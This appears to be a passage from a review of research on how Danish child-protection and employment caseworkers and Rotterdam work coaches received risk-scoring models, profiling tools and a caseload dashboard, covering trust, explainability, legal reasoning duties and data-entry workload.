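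In municipality Y, the project manager introduced the tool to the test team as a new colleague called "Naomi Notifications", who was like an intern and would improve with guidance. The team instead saw it as a search function, like the one in a word processor. They thought it was already as good as it could be, so they didn't give the feedback the managers hoped for. Their description was fairly accurate, since the tool looked for emails with words that suggested urgency. According to the project manager, the team later stopped using it because it had begun to mark emails incorrectly.

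### A second opinion in Silkeborg and Hjørring

The tool in Silkeborg and Hjørring was closer to Allegheny's. It calculated a risk score for the child from municipal records and the type of referral. The pilot ran from November 2018 to February 2019, according to *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol* (2022), a legal review of the project. Social workers scored the risk themselves before seeing the tool's score, and could then revise their own.

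Social workers changed their number in 21 percent of cases after seeing the model's score. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign of some trust in the model. But TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter explains that staff tried the tool only after they had finished the ordinary casework, so it had no real effect on their decisions. It is easy to change a number that doesn't affect a decision, and social workers might have been more stubborn about a real one. They might also have relied on the score more with a 24-hour deadline approaching. The figure shows that a score could make social workers think again, but not how often it would have changed what happened to a family.

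Two of the cases show different responses to the tool's score. In one, a 16-year-old had committed a crime. The social worker rated the risk at 4, saw that the tool's score was 10, and raised the rating to 8. The other case involved suspected neglect of a two-year-old. The social worker rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating after seeing the tool's score of 1.

Hansen and colleagues obtained the formula behind these scores through a freedom of information request. It has nine inputs, and the child's age has the largest weight. A 17-year-old with no referrals gets an 8, while a newborn with one referral for a parent's substance abuse gets a 6.

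For the two-year-old to get a 1, every input except age must have been zero. The formula gives extra weight to three types of referral: a crime by the child, physical or sexual abuse, and a parent's substance abuse. It gives no extra weight to neglect. The score therefore reflected only the child's age, so the social worker lost no information by ignoring it.

The 16-year-old's case is more worrying. The formula gives a 16-year-old with no history a 7, and a single referral for a crime raises this to 10. The social worker who went from 4 to 8 may have been reacting only to the child's age and the crime, both of which were known before the score appeared. A second opinion is useful when it adds information or weighs the same facts better, but the score may only have counted these two facts again, with a heavy weight on age.

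Age counted for so much because the developers had trained the model to predict events like referrals and placements outside the home, which are more common among older children. Fewer referrals don't mean that younger children are maltreated less, since a baby can't tell a teacher what is happening at home. Hansen and colleagues had no access to the training data or to results on the model's performance, so they could show how the formula scores a given child but not how often it was wrong about the 208 children in the pilot.

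### What was the score a score of?

In the interviews, social workers said they don't assess a referral with one number. They ask whether the child is safe now, and then what would happen in the long run if nobody helped the family. Different facts matter for each question. Screeners in Allegheny had a similar difficulty with a score that covered the next two years.

The audit suggests that the Danish social workers had good reason to object. The developers counted a child as maltreated if, within six months of a referral, the child was placed outside the home, was the subject of a serious new referral, or received a preventive measure under the Social Services Act. Preventive measures range from practical help and places in youth clubs to foster care, and Hansen and colleagues could not establish which ones the developers had included. So a high score didn't mean that a child was in immediate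 danger, and because the outcomes counted may have included offers of help, it didn't clearly mean that the child was heading for serious harm either.

The scale also made social workers' scores hard to compare with the tool's. Like the Douglas County score, the tool's score was a rank, so roughly a fifth of referrals could be expected to score 9 or 10 and another fifth 1 or 2. About half of the social workers' final scores were 5, 6 or 7, and they gave far fewer very high or very low ones. A social worker's 7 could therefore express much the same level of concern as the tool's 9, and some of the apparent disagreements in the pilot may have been only differences in how the scale was used.

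American screeners also complained that a family's old history inflated its score. That complaint would have applied less in Silkeborg and Hjørring, where only one of the nine inputs, the number of placements in the past five years, covered more than the past year. One placement raised the score about as much as the child being two and a half years older. Recent referrals counted for more, and the formula ignored who had made them, so a parent who made several malicious reports in a few months could have raised a child's score considerably.

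Hansen and colleagues also raise a version of the Allegheny screener's objection that the model partly predicts what the agency will do. If a high score alarmed a social worker into starting a measure, the prediction would appear correct. That can't have happened in the pilot if the casework was already finished, but it could have happened in regular use.

According to the audit, caseworkers had no part in developing the tool, and the researchers then asked them to judge it without the information or training they needed. The caseworkers did say they could use some help with the number of referrals. This differs from the view in the Copenhagen centre, but caseworkers can want help with a growing number of referrals and still find it easy to pick out the urgent ones.

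The project team later built a new version that dealt with some of these problems. A 10 now meant that a child was in the highest-risk tenth of referred children of the same age, and the screen showed which information had gone into the score and how much it mattered. The new version also predicted a simpler event, a placement within a year. According to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), the team had wanted to study how social workers and families experienced the tool. After public criticism and doubts about the legal basis, the team decided not to try the new version on real cases and instead planned workshops with fictional ones, which can show whether social workers understand a score but don't require them to explain it to a parent.

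During the pilot, nobody told parents or children that an algorithm had assessed their case, so social workers gained no experience of discussing a score with a family. This leaves a gap in what we know about trust. The recorded worries about families' trust come mainly from people other than social workers. The project's researchers wrote that digitalisation might strain the relationship with families by making it less human and less transparent, and a digital manager in Copenhagen feared that people would stop trusting the authorities if nobody could explain a decision. Social workers may well share these concerns, but these statements don't show that they do.

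### A third colleague or a standard answer?

The social workers' union also spoke for members who never saw any of these tools. Meilvang (2023), in *Working the Boundaries of Social Work*, analysed 63 documents from the Danish Association of Social Workers and its journals, dating from 2016 to 2022, and drew on earlier interviews with professionals and union representatives. These are public arguments by people who speak for the profession, and social workers may say something different in the office.

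The union was hopeful at first. In 2017 a social worker who later became its vice president looked forward to robots that would do "the bureaucratic stuff" so that social workers could spend their time with people. At the time, the discussion was about tasks such as record-keeping, where speech recognition might save some typing. The union grew wary once municipalities and researchers started building tools to assess children. In 2018 its president said that digital help was fine for starting sickness benefits, but that letting computers decide in cases of abuse and child protection would be "highly problematic".

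None of the Danish referral tools was meant to make decisions, so the objection to algorithms deciding cases did not apply to them. A union representative who had worked with several AI systems made a better objection in 2019. She worried that social workers who had too many cases or had only just graduated could easily slip into a standardised form of casework. A researcher who taught at a social work college asked which new graduate would dare to go against an algorithm that seemed objective.

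The Copenhagen evaluation offers some support for this worry. It found that new and inexperienced social workers were more inclined to consult the labels, especially in periods with many referrals, which are the people and conditions the union representative had in mind. But they may not have followed the labels they consulted, and the evaluation apparently didn't examine whether they changed their minds or made worse decisions. Beginners may also learn something by checking a label and then asking a colleague about it.

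By 2022 another union representative, who was involved in a project on referrals, described a more welcome role for the software. She usually discussed referrals with a colleague, and the algorithm could be "a kind of third colleague". She said people who handle the same kind of case all the time can become a bit blind, and the tool could help them ask whether they were doing what they meant to do. This is probably the clearest explanation from a Danish practitioner of how a score might be useful. But that role depends on the algorithm deciding nothing and on the social worker having a colleague to discuss the case with. A social worker with many referrals and no one to discuss them with might use the score as a shortcut.

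The union also wanted its members involved earlier. Its vice president said in 2019 that social workers know which problems technology could solve because they meet the citizens, and that employers should release them from other duties to test it. The Copenhagen result supports her, because if the developers had first asked that centre's staff what they found difficult, the answers would not have included sorting urgent referrals.

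### What counts as risk, and as judgement

Ratner and Elmholdt compare the Silkeborg and Hjørring project with the one planned in Gladsaxe, and argue that each tool was based on a different idea of risk. In Silkeborg and Hjørring, a teacher, doctor or neighbour was already worried about a child, and the score was supposed to reduce the uncertainty in assessing that worry. Gladsaxe wanted to find families before anybody had made a referral or the child had shown any symptoms. Its model would have combined information such as parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments, and a social worker would then have offered voluntary help to the families it picked out.

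This would have changed the social worker's job considerably. She would have been phoning parents because their circumstances resembled those of families that had run into trouble, rather than because somebody had expressed a worry about a child. She would also have had to find a way to tell the parents why she was calling. Ratner and Elmholdt based their argument on documents and on 15 interviews with nine project leaders, managers, statisticians, data scientists and social work researchers. Their account of the designers' intentions is persuasive, but it isn't evidence of how social workers would have felt about making those calls.

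One of the designers on the Silkeborg and Hjørring project, a social work researcher, told Ratner and Elmholdt that people call professional judgement discretion, "but I mean, in reality, it's guesswork", because social workers have nothing to help them apply general knowledge about risk to a particular child. Meilvang and Dahler (2024), in *Decision support and algorithmic support*, analysed three Danish tools for referrals and found similar aims behind them: to standardise casework, give decisions a more objective basis and remove bias. If those are the aims, two social workers who reach different conclusions about similar referrals look like a fault in the system. The union, however, sees the freedom to treat similar-looking families differently as a large part of what makes social work a profession.

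The social workers seem to have been somewhere in between. Those in the 2017 report wanted better categories, and so more standardisation, while those in the pilot wanted to keep looking at a child's situation from several angles. These wishes are compatible, since a social worker can want clearer guidance about what to look for and still want to make the final judgement.

In Copenhagen, a data scientist told Jørgensen and Nissen that using social workers' past assessments was "equal to talking to all social workers" about how they would have classified each case. The consultant hoped that the tool might also reveal that their practice had been wrong for years. A model trained on those assessments seems unlikely to reveal this. It can show that one social worker departs from what colleagues usually do, but if all of them had underestimated the same kind of referral, the model would have learned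 to underestimate it too.

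## What do Danish employment caseworkers say about predicting unemployment?

Danish job centres made a predictive tool part of their ordinary work, which Danish child protection offices never did. For about six years, caseworkers throughout the country could look up a prediction of whether a newly unemployed person would stay unemployed for long. Few of them seem to have relied on it. Caseworkers at a workshop were more hopeful about hypothetical algorithms, though interviews about real cases brought out complications that had not come up at the workshop.

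### Ten questions and a yes-or-no prediction

The National Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment (STAR) ran the national profiling tool from the end of 2015, according to *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), a complaint by Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's human rights institute. The version for people on unemployment insurance benefits started with a ten-question form on Jobnet, the public job website. Newly unemployed people had 12 weeks to complete it. The model then combined their answers with register data on age, origin, recent wages and past benefits, according to STAR's *Vejledning til Profilafklaring for dagpengemodtagere* (2019). It classified each person as either at risk or not at risk of long-term unemployment, defined as more than six months.

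The rules in the 2019 guide are simple enough to apply by hand. The main questions were how soon the person expected to find work and whether anything made it difficult. Someone who expected to need more than six months and reported a difficulty was classified as at risk, whatever the registers contained. If they reported no difficulty, the classification depended on the register data. Among 40-year-olds who gave these answers, immigrants were classified as at risk and people of Danish origin were not.

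STAR changed the rules in December 2019. According to its description to the Danish Board of Equal Treatment, the model then counted everyone who expected to be out of work for more than six months as at risk, so the prediction for them simply repeated their own answer. For people who expected a job sooner or didn't know, origin could decide the result. The Board's decision, Ligebehandlingsnævnet (2022), found that using non-Western origin in the tool did not break discrimination law.

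A caseworker preparing for the first meeting with the person could see the result on the same page as the ten answers and the register data, either in the job centre's own case system or in a staff version of Jobnet. The person had already received a message. People in the risk group read that others with similar answers or backgrounds had sometimes taken a little longer to find a job, and were told to bring three to five specific vacancies to the meeting.

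### A voluntary tool that few people used

The tool was voluntary for both the unemployed person and the caseworker, but the unemployed did not always know this. Institut for Menneskerettigheder pointed out that the welcome text asked people to fill in the form so that the job centre could handle their case as well as possible, but did not explicitly say that they could decline. STAR maintained that this information was on Jobnet. But when STAR interviewed eight people who had used the tool, some had not seen it as voluntary and had not noticed that a statistical model was assessing them (STAR, 2021).

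Caseworkers knew the tool was optional, and many chose not to use it. STAR visited eight job centres and two unemployment funds for the study and had trouble finding participants, which it thought was probably because staff weren't using the tool. Those who did use it relied mainly on the unemployed person's answers. They could start the conversation with the right subjects because they knew beforehand when the person expected to be working again and what they were thinking of doing to improve their chances. Some caseworkers said they could judge the risk better than a statistical model, and few connected the prediction with the help they offered. The study was small, but STAR had built the tool, so it had little reason to make the tool look unwanted.

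In February 2022 the employment minister told parliament that the statistical part would close for all groups. The letter, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022), cites the lack of systematic use and the data protection rule that an authority may collect only the data it needs for a purpose. The ministry kept the questionnaire, which caseworkers had found useful and which between 80,000 and 140,000 people were filling in each year. The decision came more than two months before the ruling on discrimination.

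### Votes on an imagined algorithm

Caseworkers might reject this prediction but still want other kinds of help. Flügge and colleagues explored this in October 2019 at a workshop they organised with the Danish Association of Social Workers. The 35 to 40 caseworkers who attended came from several kinds of public service, and only nine or ten had worked in a job centre.

After a short introduction to AI, the caseworkers discussed an invented case in groups. The case was about a 40-year-old with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. The job centre first classed this person as "job-ready" and later as "activity-ready", which means not ready to take a job. The case included four decisions for a caseworker to make, several of them about an internship, which is a placement with an employer that tests and develops a person's ability to work. For each decision,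 participants voted individually on whether an algorithm should make it, advise on it or have no role.

| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether a gentle start to an internship is the right way forward | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the person to a less demanding internship after a health evaluation | 1 | 13 | 7 |

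The caseworkers clearly preferred advice to automation. But the votes are weaker evidence about job centres than they seem, because at least a third of the people in the room are missing from the counts, and people with job-centre experience made up less than half of the voters even if all of them voted.

It is also unclear what people were voting for, because neither the researchers nor the participants distinguished between types of AI. An algorithm that requests medical records could be a statistical model that guesses who is ill, or a fixed rule that sends a letter whenever the law requires one. The nine people who would let an algorithm decide may well have had a fixed rule in mind. Caseworkers argued that some groups have to provide medical documentation anyway, so software could just as well request it. One said that an algorithm could perhaps decide if the criteria were very simple,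 but admitted not knowing what they were.

The voters disagreed most about the fourth decision, whether to move someone to a less demanding internship. This depends on reading a health evaluation and judging what the person can manage. Flügge and colleagues connect the wider spread of votes to the greater complexity of the decision and of the rules and data behind it. Seven of the 21 voters wanted no algorithm involved, while 13 wanted advice from one. Some wanted an estimate of whether the person would complete the internship, but others wanted help understanding the medical documents. One caseworker swore about not being able to tell what doctors were writing. Software that explains medical records would help with this without predicting anything.

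Advice also appealed to caseworkers because they could use it to persuade people, including the managers who had to approve the cost of medical reports. One imagined telling an unemployed person that a recommendation was based on what had helped most people in the same situation, not just three cases. This could be a good argument, but only if the caseworker can explain how the situations are the same.

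Some participants worried that their own skills would suffer. One compared the algorithm to a GPS, which leaves people lost in Copenhagen if they never learned to find their way without it. Caseworkers are responsible for up to 50 people at a time, and some feared that under this pressure they would follow an easy suggestion like lemmings.

### When to ask for a medical record

No voter had objected to involving an algorithm in requests for medical records. Flügge and colleagues then interviewed four caseworkers and a manager from job centres for about an hour each, and later checked their findings in short phone calls with four or five more caseworkers (the paper gives both numbers). They also observed a job centre for nine hours, sitting in on six meetings between caseworkers and unemployed people. After these interviews and observations, requesting records no longer looked simple.

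One difficulty is that the right first step depends on why the person is out of work. A job-ready person may have lost a job because the company was cutting staff or because they quarrelled with the boss, and a medical record wouldn't show that. Arthritis cases often require documentation that a system could request automatically. With mental illness, even the person may not know how far the condition is keeping them out of work, and the doctors may not have reached a diagnosis yet. One caseworker had recently held a first meeting in a psychiatric hospital with a patient who was about to go home. She would normally start such a case by getting the medical record, but on reflection she thought that wasn't always right, even in a case like this.

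The other difficulty is trust. Caseworkers said they can help someone back towards work only if the two trust each other, and an unemployed person may take a request for medical records as a sign of distrust or a show of power. The question in the workshop was whether to request the records, but much of the skill was in deciding when. Suppose that at the first meeting, the 40-year-old in the workshop case mentions feeling low. The person may say less at the next meeting if the caseworker immediately asks for psychiatric records, but may see the same request as an offer of help if she waits until they know each other better.

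An algorithm could in principle advise on timing too, but it would need to know how the relationship was going, and caseworkers learn most of that from the conversation itself. Flügge and colleagues suggest that one solution might be to keep AI away from the moment of decision altogether. They also draw a lesson about method, since the caseworkers had oversimplified their work when discussing it in the abstract. However, the interviewees were different people with more experience of job centres, which may explain some of the contrast.

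### One name on the record

A job centre's system records a decision as the work of one caseworker. Flügge and colleagues argue that this misleads designers, because the caseworkers they observed depended on other people at almost every step.

Before meeting an unemployed person, a caseworker reads colleagues' notes on earlier meetings, which may warn that the person is depressed or easily becomes aggressive. She may also need a doctor's report, but it is written about an illness rather than fitness for a job, so she has to interpret what it means for the person's ability to work. If she arranges an internship, she learns how it is going from the unemployed person and someone at the host company. When a case is difficult, she asks a colleague.

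One caseworker described a woman who had used cannabis heavily for several years. Neither the drug use nor treatment for it was enough alone to exempt the woman from the requirements for job-ready people, such as sending two job applications a week. The caseworker still registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could start treatment. The caseworker also suggested a joint meeting with the woman and her rehabilitation counsellor, partly to avoid double bookings. Otherwise, she expected the woman to miss either rehab or appointments at the job centre, and then she would have to sanction her.

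The system records this as a sick-leave registration by one caseworker, but the plan only made sense if the counsellor was working with the woman at the same time. A model trained on such registrations would have little information about why the arrangement was reasonable, only its outcome.

One workshop participant pointed out that caseworkers would have less need to talk to colleagues if software gave the advice they usually get from each other. Talking to a colleague lets a caseworker describe the unemployed person, answer questions and hear why the colleague disagrees, which a prediction on a screen doesn't allow unless somebody explains it.

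### Fifty variables and no explanation

Explanation was a central problem with ASTA, a commercial profiling tool that some Danish municipalities bought for their job centres. Flügge, Møller and colleagues (2022), in *Algoritmer til beslutningsstøtte i det offentlige*, studied its use in Lyngby-Taarbæk, a municipality north of Copenhagen that began a trial in December 2020. They held 16 interviews with four caseworkers between May and October 2021 and observed their work for ten hours. Managers chose the four, which might have discouraged criticism, but the researchers let the caseworkers read and comment on the report before the managers saw it.

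ASTA differed from the national tool in ways that mattered to caseworkers. It calculated an unemployed person's risk from 50 variables in existing records, not from the person's answers to questions. It rated that risk once a week for the first four weeks as low, medium or high, which the office called green, yellow and red. The rating also had consequences before anyone had met the person. The job centre called yellow and red people to a first meeting after four to six weeks and green people after six to eight, though often sooner if there was room in the calendar. By default, green people then got an online job-search course, while the others got weekly meetings with a personal job broker. A caseworker who disagreed could choose differently after the first meeting, with the managers' support, but could not change the colour in the system.

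All four caseworkers looked at the colour, and none followed it automatically. One said she used it to see whether it matched her own opinion. Three of the four thought the tool rated far too many people yellow. One caseworker estimated that it gave that rating to about 250 of every 300 newly unemployed people, and said she could not use a system that mostly gave her people who were "neither one nor the other". Screeners in Pennsylvania and Colorado had the same complaint about scores in the middle of the scale.

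Some of the disagreement may have come from different ideas of what ASTA predicted. The office expected people rated green to find work within three months, so the caseworkers compared the number of green ratings with the number of people who did. ASTA was supposed to predict long-term unemployment, which official Danish statistics define as being out of work for at least 80 percent of a 52-week period. One caseworker put the limit for long-term unemployment at about six months, another put it at about a year, and a third called it "elastic". If a person rated green finds a job after five months, the rating is wrong by the office's measure but not by the official one. Neither the caseworkers nor their managers knew how often the ratings were right, and Flügge and colleagues could not say whether ASTA or the caseworkers predicted better.

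The caseworkers also saw ratings they couldn't explain. They asked why an older woman with arthritis and dyslexia was rated green when a carpenter who had been unemployed for two months was rated yellow. They could open a list of all 50 variables with the person's values, but it didn't show how much each one affected the rating. One caseworker said there was no time to go through them all. Another called the list the person's "life on a piece of paper" and found it impossible to get an overview. For many people, especially those rated yellow, some of the values were missing.

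When the caseworkers went through the list with the researchers, they found some variables sensible, such as the number of regions in which someone had applied for jobs. Others puzzled them, including the longitude of the person's home, whether the person lived in a flat, and whether the person allowed the job centre to send text messages. A variable can help predict unemployment without causing it, so including these was not necessarily a mistake. The caseworkers objected more strongly to a variable that counted updates to the person's job log. Unemployment funds often told people about the log only a couple of weeks after they became unemployed, so ASTA's first ratings depended partly on a task that people didn't yet know they had.

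A caseworker also said that personality mattered a great deal for getting a job, and that ASTA could not tell from the records whether someone was likeable, very overweight or smelled bad. She may be right that employers care about these things, but such impressions could also easily lead her to misjudge someone. In *Drømmen om datadrevet velfærd*, Pors, Pedersen and Kirkegaard observed municipal managers who hoped that AI would improve employment services, and found that this hope came with criticism of frontline judgement for relying too much on personal experience.

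### Giving a reason to the unemployed person

A caseworker who follows a rating may have to justify it to the person it concerns. Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev (2023), in *Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige*, use the Lyngby-Taarbæk interviews to show why this is difficult under Danish law. An authority must give reasons for any decision that is not fully in the citizen's favour, including the rules, facts and assessments the caseworker gave weight to. Citing "an overall assessment" is never enough. If the person objects that the system's rating is wrong, the caseworker must also respond to that objection.

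Suppose ASTA rates a carpenter red although builders are short of staff, and the caseworker sends him to weekly meetings. One of the four said that in such cases she looked in the file for health problems or a long history of benefits. If she finds either, the rating was useful because it prompted her to look, and she can give what she found as her reason. If she finds neither and follows the rating anyway, the only reason she can give the carpenter is the rating itself.

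Human judgement can be hard to explain too. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues mention earlier legal work arguing that the duty to give reasons should be no stricter for an algorithm than for a human caseworker. That seems right, but it doesn't help the caseworker much. She can tell the carpenter that she thinks he interviews badly, and he can dispute it, but neither of them can argue with a weight in the model that they can't see. The article applies the law to interviews that others conducted, so it identifies a legal problem without showing that any caseworker in Lyngby-Taarbæk failed to justify a decision.

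The supplier, Schultz, reported in January 2022 that a new version with fewer variables could explain which parts of a person's data had influenced the rating. This would have met one of the caseworkers' main complaints, but they had little chance to find out whether it worked. *Erfaringer fra digitalisering på beskæftigelsesområdet*, a presentation by Flügge and Møller for parliament's employment committee, says that the job centre dropped ASTA in May 2022 and Schultz withdrew it in August. Between those two decisions, the Danish data protection authority published an opinion that job centres could not rely on citizens' consent to the processing, because consent in that situation was not voluntary.

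Flügge and Møller told the committee that profiling algorithms give caseworkers no value. Their report had concluded only that ASTA was not a clear gain. The report's weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the evidence comes from four people using an early version of one tool, and some of them did check the file when the colour surprised them.

### Austrian hopes for future AI

Austrian employment counsellors also had hopes for AI. In *The taming of sociodigital anticipations*, Zenkl (2025) interviewed 23 of them about technology that might come to their offices. He uses "taming" to describe how they made an uncertain future less threatening by imagining AI that would fit into their institution and fix its problems. They had too little time for clients and felt that they were increasingly looking after computer systems, but they imagined that more advanced systems would give them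 back time and discretion, and so make counselling more human.

The Danish workshop participants also wanted AI to play a supporting role. One pictured it as Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, which would point out that somebody had failed to complete nine internships in a row and then leave the decision to the caseworker. Workers in both countries wanted to keep the conversation and the final judgement for themselves, but they were describing systems that nobody had yet asked them to use. In Lyngby-Taarbæk the caseworkers did keep the final judgement, but the software meant to support them gave them a colour and a list they had no time to read.

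## How have data tools changed the work of Dutch benefits staff?

The benefits office in Rotterdam gave its staff a dashboard that makes no predictions. It seems to have changed their daily work much more than predictive tools changed the work of caseworkers in Danish job centres, few of whom relied on the predictions. Rotterdam staff have to keep the dashboard's data complete, and many told Kersing that this took time away from the people they were supposed to be helping. Other Dutch benefits staff worked with models that selected people for fraud checks, but the public accounts of that work come mainly from managers, officials and claimants.

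### A caseload on one screen

The Rotterdam staff are work coaches, caseworkers in the city's Work and Income Department who help unemployed people on benefits back into work. The department introduced the dashboard in 2021. It lists a coach's clients with details such as age, gender, health problems, date of last contact and whether they have a CV on file. If an employer needs somebody with a driving licence, the coach can filter the list for clients who have one. Before the dashboard, coaches had to go through the files by hand.

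Kersing followed 12 teams in September and October 2021, while the dashboard was being introduced. Three of the teams specialised in asylum seekers, ex-convicts and people with several problems at once. She interviewed 16 work coaches, eight team managers and ten quality officers, who monitor a team's data and services, and spent about nine hours observing seven meetings and workshops. Only five of the coaches were regular ones. The others had a special role in introducing the dashboard, and most people in such roles had volunteered because they already liked working with data. The interviews may therefore make coaches in general seem keener than they were, although managers and quality officers also talked about reluctant colleagues.

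The interviews are better evidence about data entry than about how coaches would use predictions. Risk models depend on records that someone has to enter, and in Rotterdam that was the coaches' job. They described what the work was like and what they sometimes did to get it over with. Because the dashboard gives no risk score, the interviews can't show whether these coaches would trust a prediction, when they would override one or how they would explain one to a client.

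### Two ideas of the job

Kersing distinguishes two role identities, or ways the coaches saw themselves and their work. A client coach thinks the job is mainly about personal contact, and would rather help one person thoroughly than help as many as possible. A caseload manager also cares about contact but thinks more about the whole group, and enjoys planning, setting priorities and keeping track of numbers. These are two ends of a scale, so a coach can be a bit of both.

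Suppose a client has been out of work for six years and can't say what kind of job he wants. A client coach sees helping him work that out as her job, but she can't do it by filtering a dashboard. The dashboard is much more useful for a client who wants production work and can start on Monday. A caseload manager with a vacancy to fill can find him and similar clients in a few clicks. She also sees a benefit in entering his details properly, because she expects to search for them later.

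The dashboard also came with new duties. Team managers used to give each coach about ten files a week. Now each coach has her own caseload and has to decide whom to see next, using the dashboard as a guide. Some coaches experienced this as freedom, and one liked being able to look things up without depending on anyone else. But client coaches had also taken on a manager's task on top of their own, and one quality officer remarked that the office was suddenly asking "emotional people" to be businesslike and systematic.

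Resistance was strongest in the specialised teams, where some staff called work with the dashboard "mass production" and thought it unsuitable for clients who needed a lot of attention. But only a small minority of client coaches refused to use it at all. Most did what a manager or quality officer asked and no more. They saw one clear advantage in the dashboard, which let them find and contact clients they hadn't seen for over three months.

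How staff saw their job may not fully explain their attitude to the dashboard. Most of the caseload managers had helped to introduce it, so they had more training in it and more influence over it. They may have liked it because it suited their idea of the job, but they may also have come to see the job that way because they knew the tool well. Interviews from a single autumn can't distinguish between these explanations. Some client coaches said they lacked the digital or analytical skills to use the dashboard well, and one rated herself six out of ten. Better training might have won over a few of them, but it wouldn't have given them more time with clients.

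### 120 clients and a weekly list

Each coach had about 120 clients. Most said this was too many to know people well and help them properly, and thought 80 would be workable. They estimated that administration linked to the dashboard took 70 to 80 percent of their time, leaving the rest for personal contact.

In a 36-hour week, 20 to 30 percent is between 7 and 11 hours, or about four or five minutes for each of 120 clients. With 80 clients, it would be only five to eight minutes each. Cutting administration to half the week would help more, because it would give each of the 120 clients nine minutes.

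The percentages are the coaches' own estimates; nobody timed their work. Some of the administration would have existed without the dashboard, and Kersing gives no comparable figure for the period before it. The estimates also date from an unusually difficult period, autumn 2021, when the pandemic had put more people out of work and the department was running eight-week drives to repair different parts of its data, such as CVs and plans of action. The split may have improved later. Still, the managers and quality officers agreed that the coaches were under pressure, and said most of them were in "survival mode".

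Coaches coped by choosing whom to help. Some started with clients who were ready for a job, because those clients took less time. Others mostly dealt with clients who contacted them, so they paid less attention to those who didn't.

Coaches were under pressure to complete their data, and every week they received a list of what was missing from their files. Partly to keep their names off the list, some began to use the first meeting with a new client to fill in everything the dashboard required, including details they thought wouldn't help that client. They didn't have time to find out who the client was and what he needed until the second meeting.

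This is a small change in procedure, but a client who has just applied for benefits may well notice it. He comes in worried about money and spends the hour answering questions, some of which his coach considers pointless. Danish job-centre caseworkers worried that asking for medical records too early would damage trust, and a first meeting like this seems to carry a similar risk. But Kersing didn't interview clients about the dashboard, and it is unclear whether they knew their coaches were using one.

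The lists may not have improved the quality of the data much either. One experienced coach admitted to "filling just for the sake of filling" to avoid questions from a manager. Quality officers found contradictory or incorrect information in files, and some coaches didn't know what the dashboard's terms meant, so a file can be complete and still be poor. If the city ever trained a predictive model on these records, the model would learn partly from entries coaches made to stay off a list.

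A team manager gave an example of what the data leave out. An alderman, a member of the city's executive, wanted coaches to talk to clients about education. A coach can ask whether a client wants education, record a yes and move on, and the dashboard will count this as a conversation about education. The manager didn't doubt the numbers but wondered whether the client had felt heard. Kersing adds that staff felt this political pressure before elections, when an alderman might want such a number to show.

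### "Work smarter, not harder"

The managers thought the dashboard was the solution to the workload. Its main advocate was the process manager who designed and introduced it. She had been a work coach in the department and had persuaded former colleagues to hire her for the project. In workshops she told coaches that the tasks they saw as separate chores were steps on one route that a client follows, and that data would help them see the route. She also argued that working with data gave clients personal attention, since a coach could find a tailor-made solution with "two or three mouse clicks". Over time, she said, coaches who worked more efficiently would also have fewer clients on their lists.

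Much of this is sensible. A coach with 120 clients can't remember them all, and the ones she forgets are likely to be those who don't call. Filtering a list is better than going through 120 files by hand for every vacancy. The data were poor at the start, so the coaches had to put in work before they got anything back. Kersing arrived when they had done most of that work and seen little of the benefit.

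The dashboard saved time only when it contained what a coach needed, and often it didn't. Some coaches said that for most vacancies they needed to know a client's work experience, type of education and job preferences. Clients had given some of this information in an online questionnaire, but coaches had to copy it into the main database by hand. Even then it did not automatically appear in the dashboard, so coaches had to search the files again. One coach thought an intern could do the data entry. A team manager reported that some coaches put off their registrations because the department had promised extra administrative help.

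Client coaches also objected that their days were hard to plan because phone calls, emails and client meetings always came first, whatever the dashboard showed. When Kersing asked them how the dashboard had improved the service, most struggled to give a concrete example. She and her co-authors regard the benefit to clients as unproven. Nobody in the study compared how many people found work, or how long they kept it, with and without the dashboard, so the managers could still be right. The department kept the dashboard after the process manager left, and Kersing describes it as still in use.

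### Colleagues who can see each other's figures

Kersing used the same interviews for a second study, *Dashboard-driven change* (2025), about how the dashboard affected relations between colleagues. The process manager had assigned everyone a role, but people didn't always keep to it.

| Role | What the process manager planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | Support coaches and stop assigning their cases | Gave more support, but in at least one team still had to tell coaches when their figures were too low |
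| Quality officer (a new post) | Monitor the team's data and the quality of its service | Sent lists of missing data, but some preferred to support colleagues |
| Key-user (an experienced coach) | Collect the team's suggestions for improving the dashboard | Gained a say in what data all coaches recorded |
| Superuser (an experienced coach) | Teach colleagues to use the dashboard | Often checked their colleagues' figures as well |

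Neither team managers nor quality officers were eager to do the monitoring. Several superusers did it although it wasn't in their job description. One of them secretly checked the quality officer's lists for anything he had missed, while complaining that having two people do this was a waste of work.

Superusers and key-users tended to enjoy being compared with colleagues, which is easier for people who know the system well and have good figures. A key-user spoke of "healthy competition" and liked to ask a colleague with a higher score how she did it. Team managers compared their teams too, and one got "a kick" out of seeing more clients leave benefits for work than in similar teams. A regular coach said it felt like a battle, and "very intimate", when colleagues could see her open tasks.

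Clients can also affect those figures. One regular coach had many clients who were far from being able to work. He said getting them moving was slow, and he wasn't happy when he looked at the dashboard's count of people who had left benefits. He wanted the people he helped never to have to come back to benefits, but the department still gave more weight to how many found work than to whether the work lasted. His manager, though, didn't put much weight on the number.

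Another regular coach admitted to focusing on clients who would make progress, and added that this was "not exactly how it should be". Kersing and her co-authors attribute such cherry-picking to competition. Competition is probably part of the reason, but coaches also said they favoured easier clients because their caseloads were too large, and they might have done so even if nobody had looked at their figures.

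Many coaches at first feared that managers would use the dashboard only to check on them, but that fear largely faded. Managers said they used to open a file in their monthly talks with coaches and ask about the coach's choices, but now discussed what the coach was struggling with and how to improve. Coaches could still feel they had lost control of their work. One team told its manager that all it did was update lists. Some coaches kept their own lists or recorded as little as possible.

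The specialised teams, whose clients most needed personal attention, had the least influence over the dashboard. The process manager changed it only if the change was useful to every team, and the specialised teams were always in the minority. They tried to adapt to a tool built around other teams' clients, but she eventually left them out of the project.

### Filters and the people they miss

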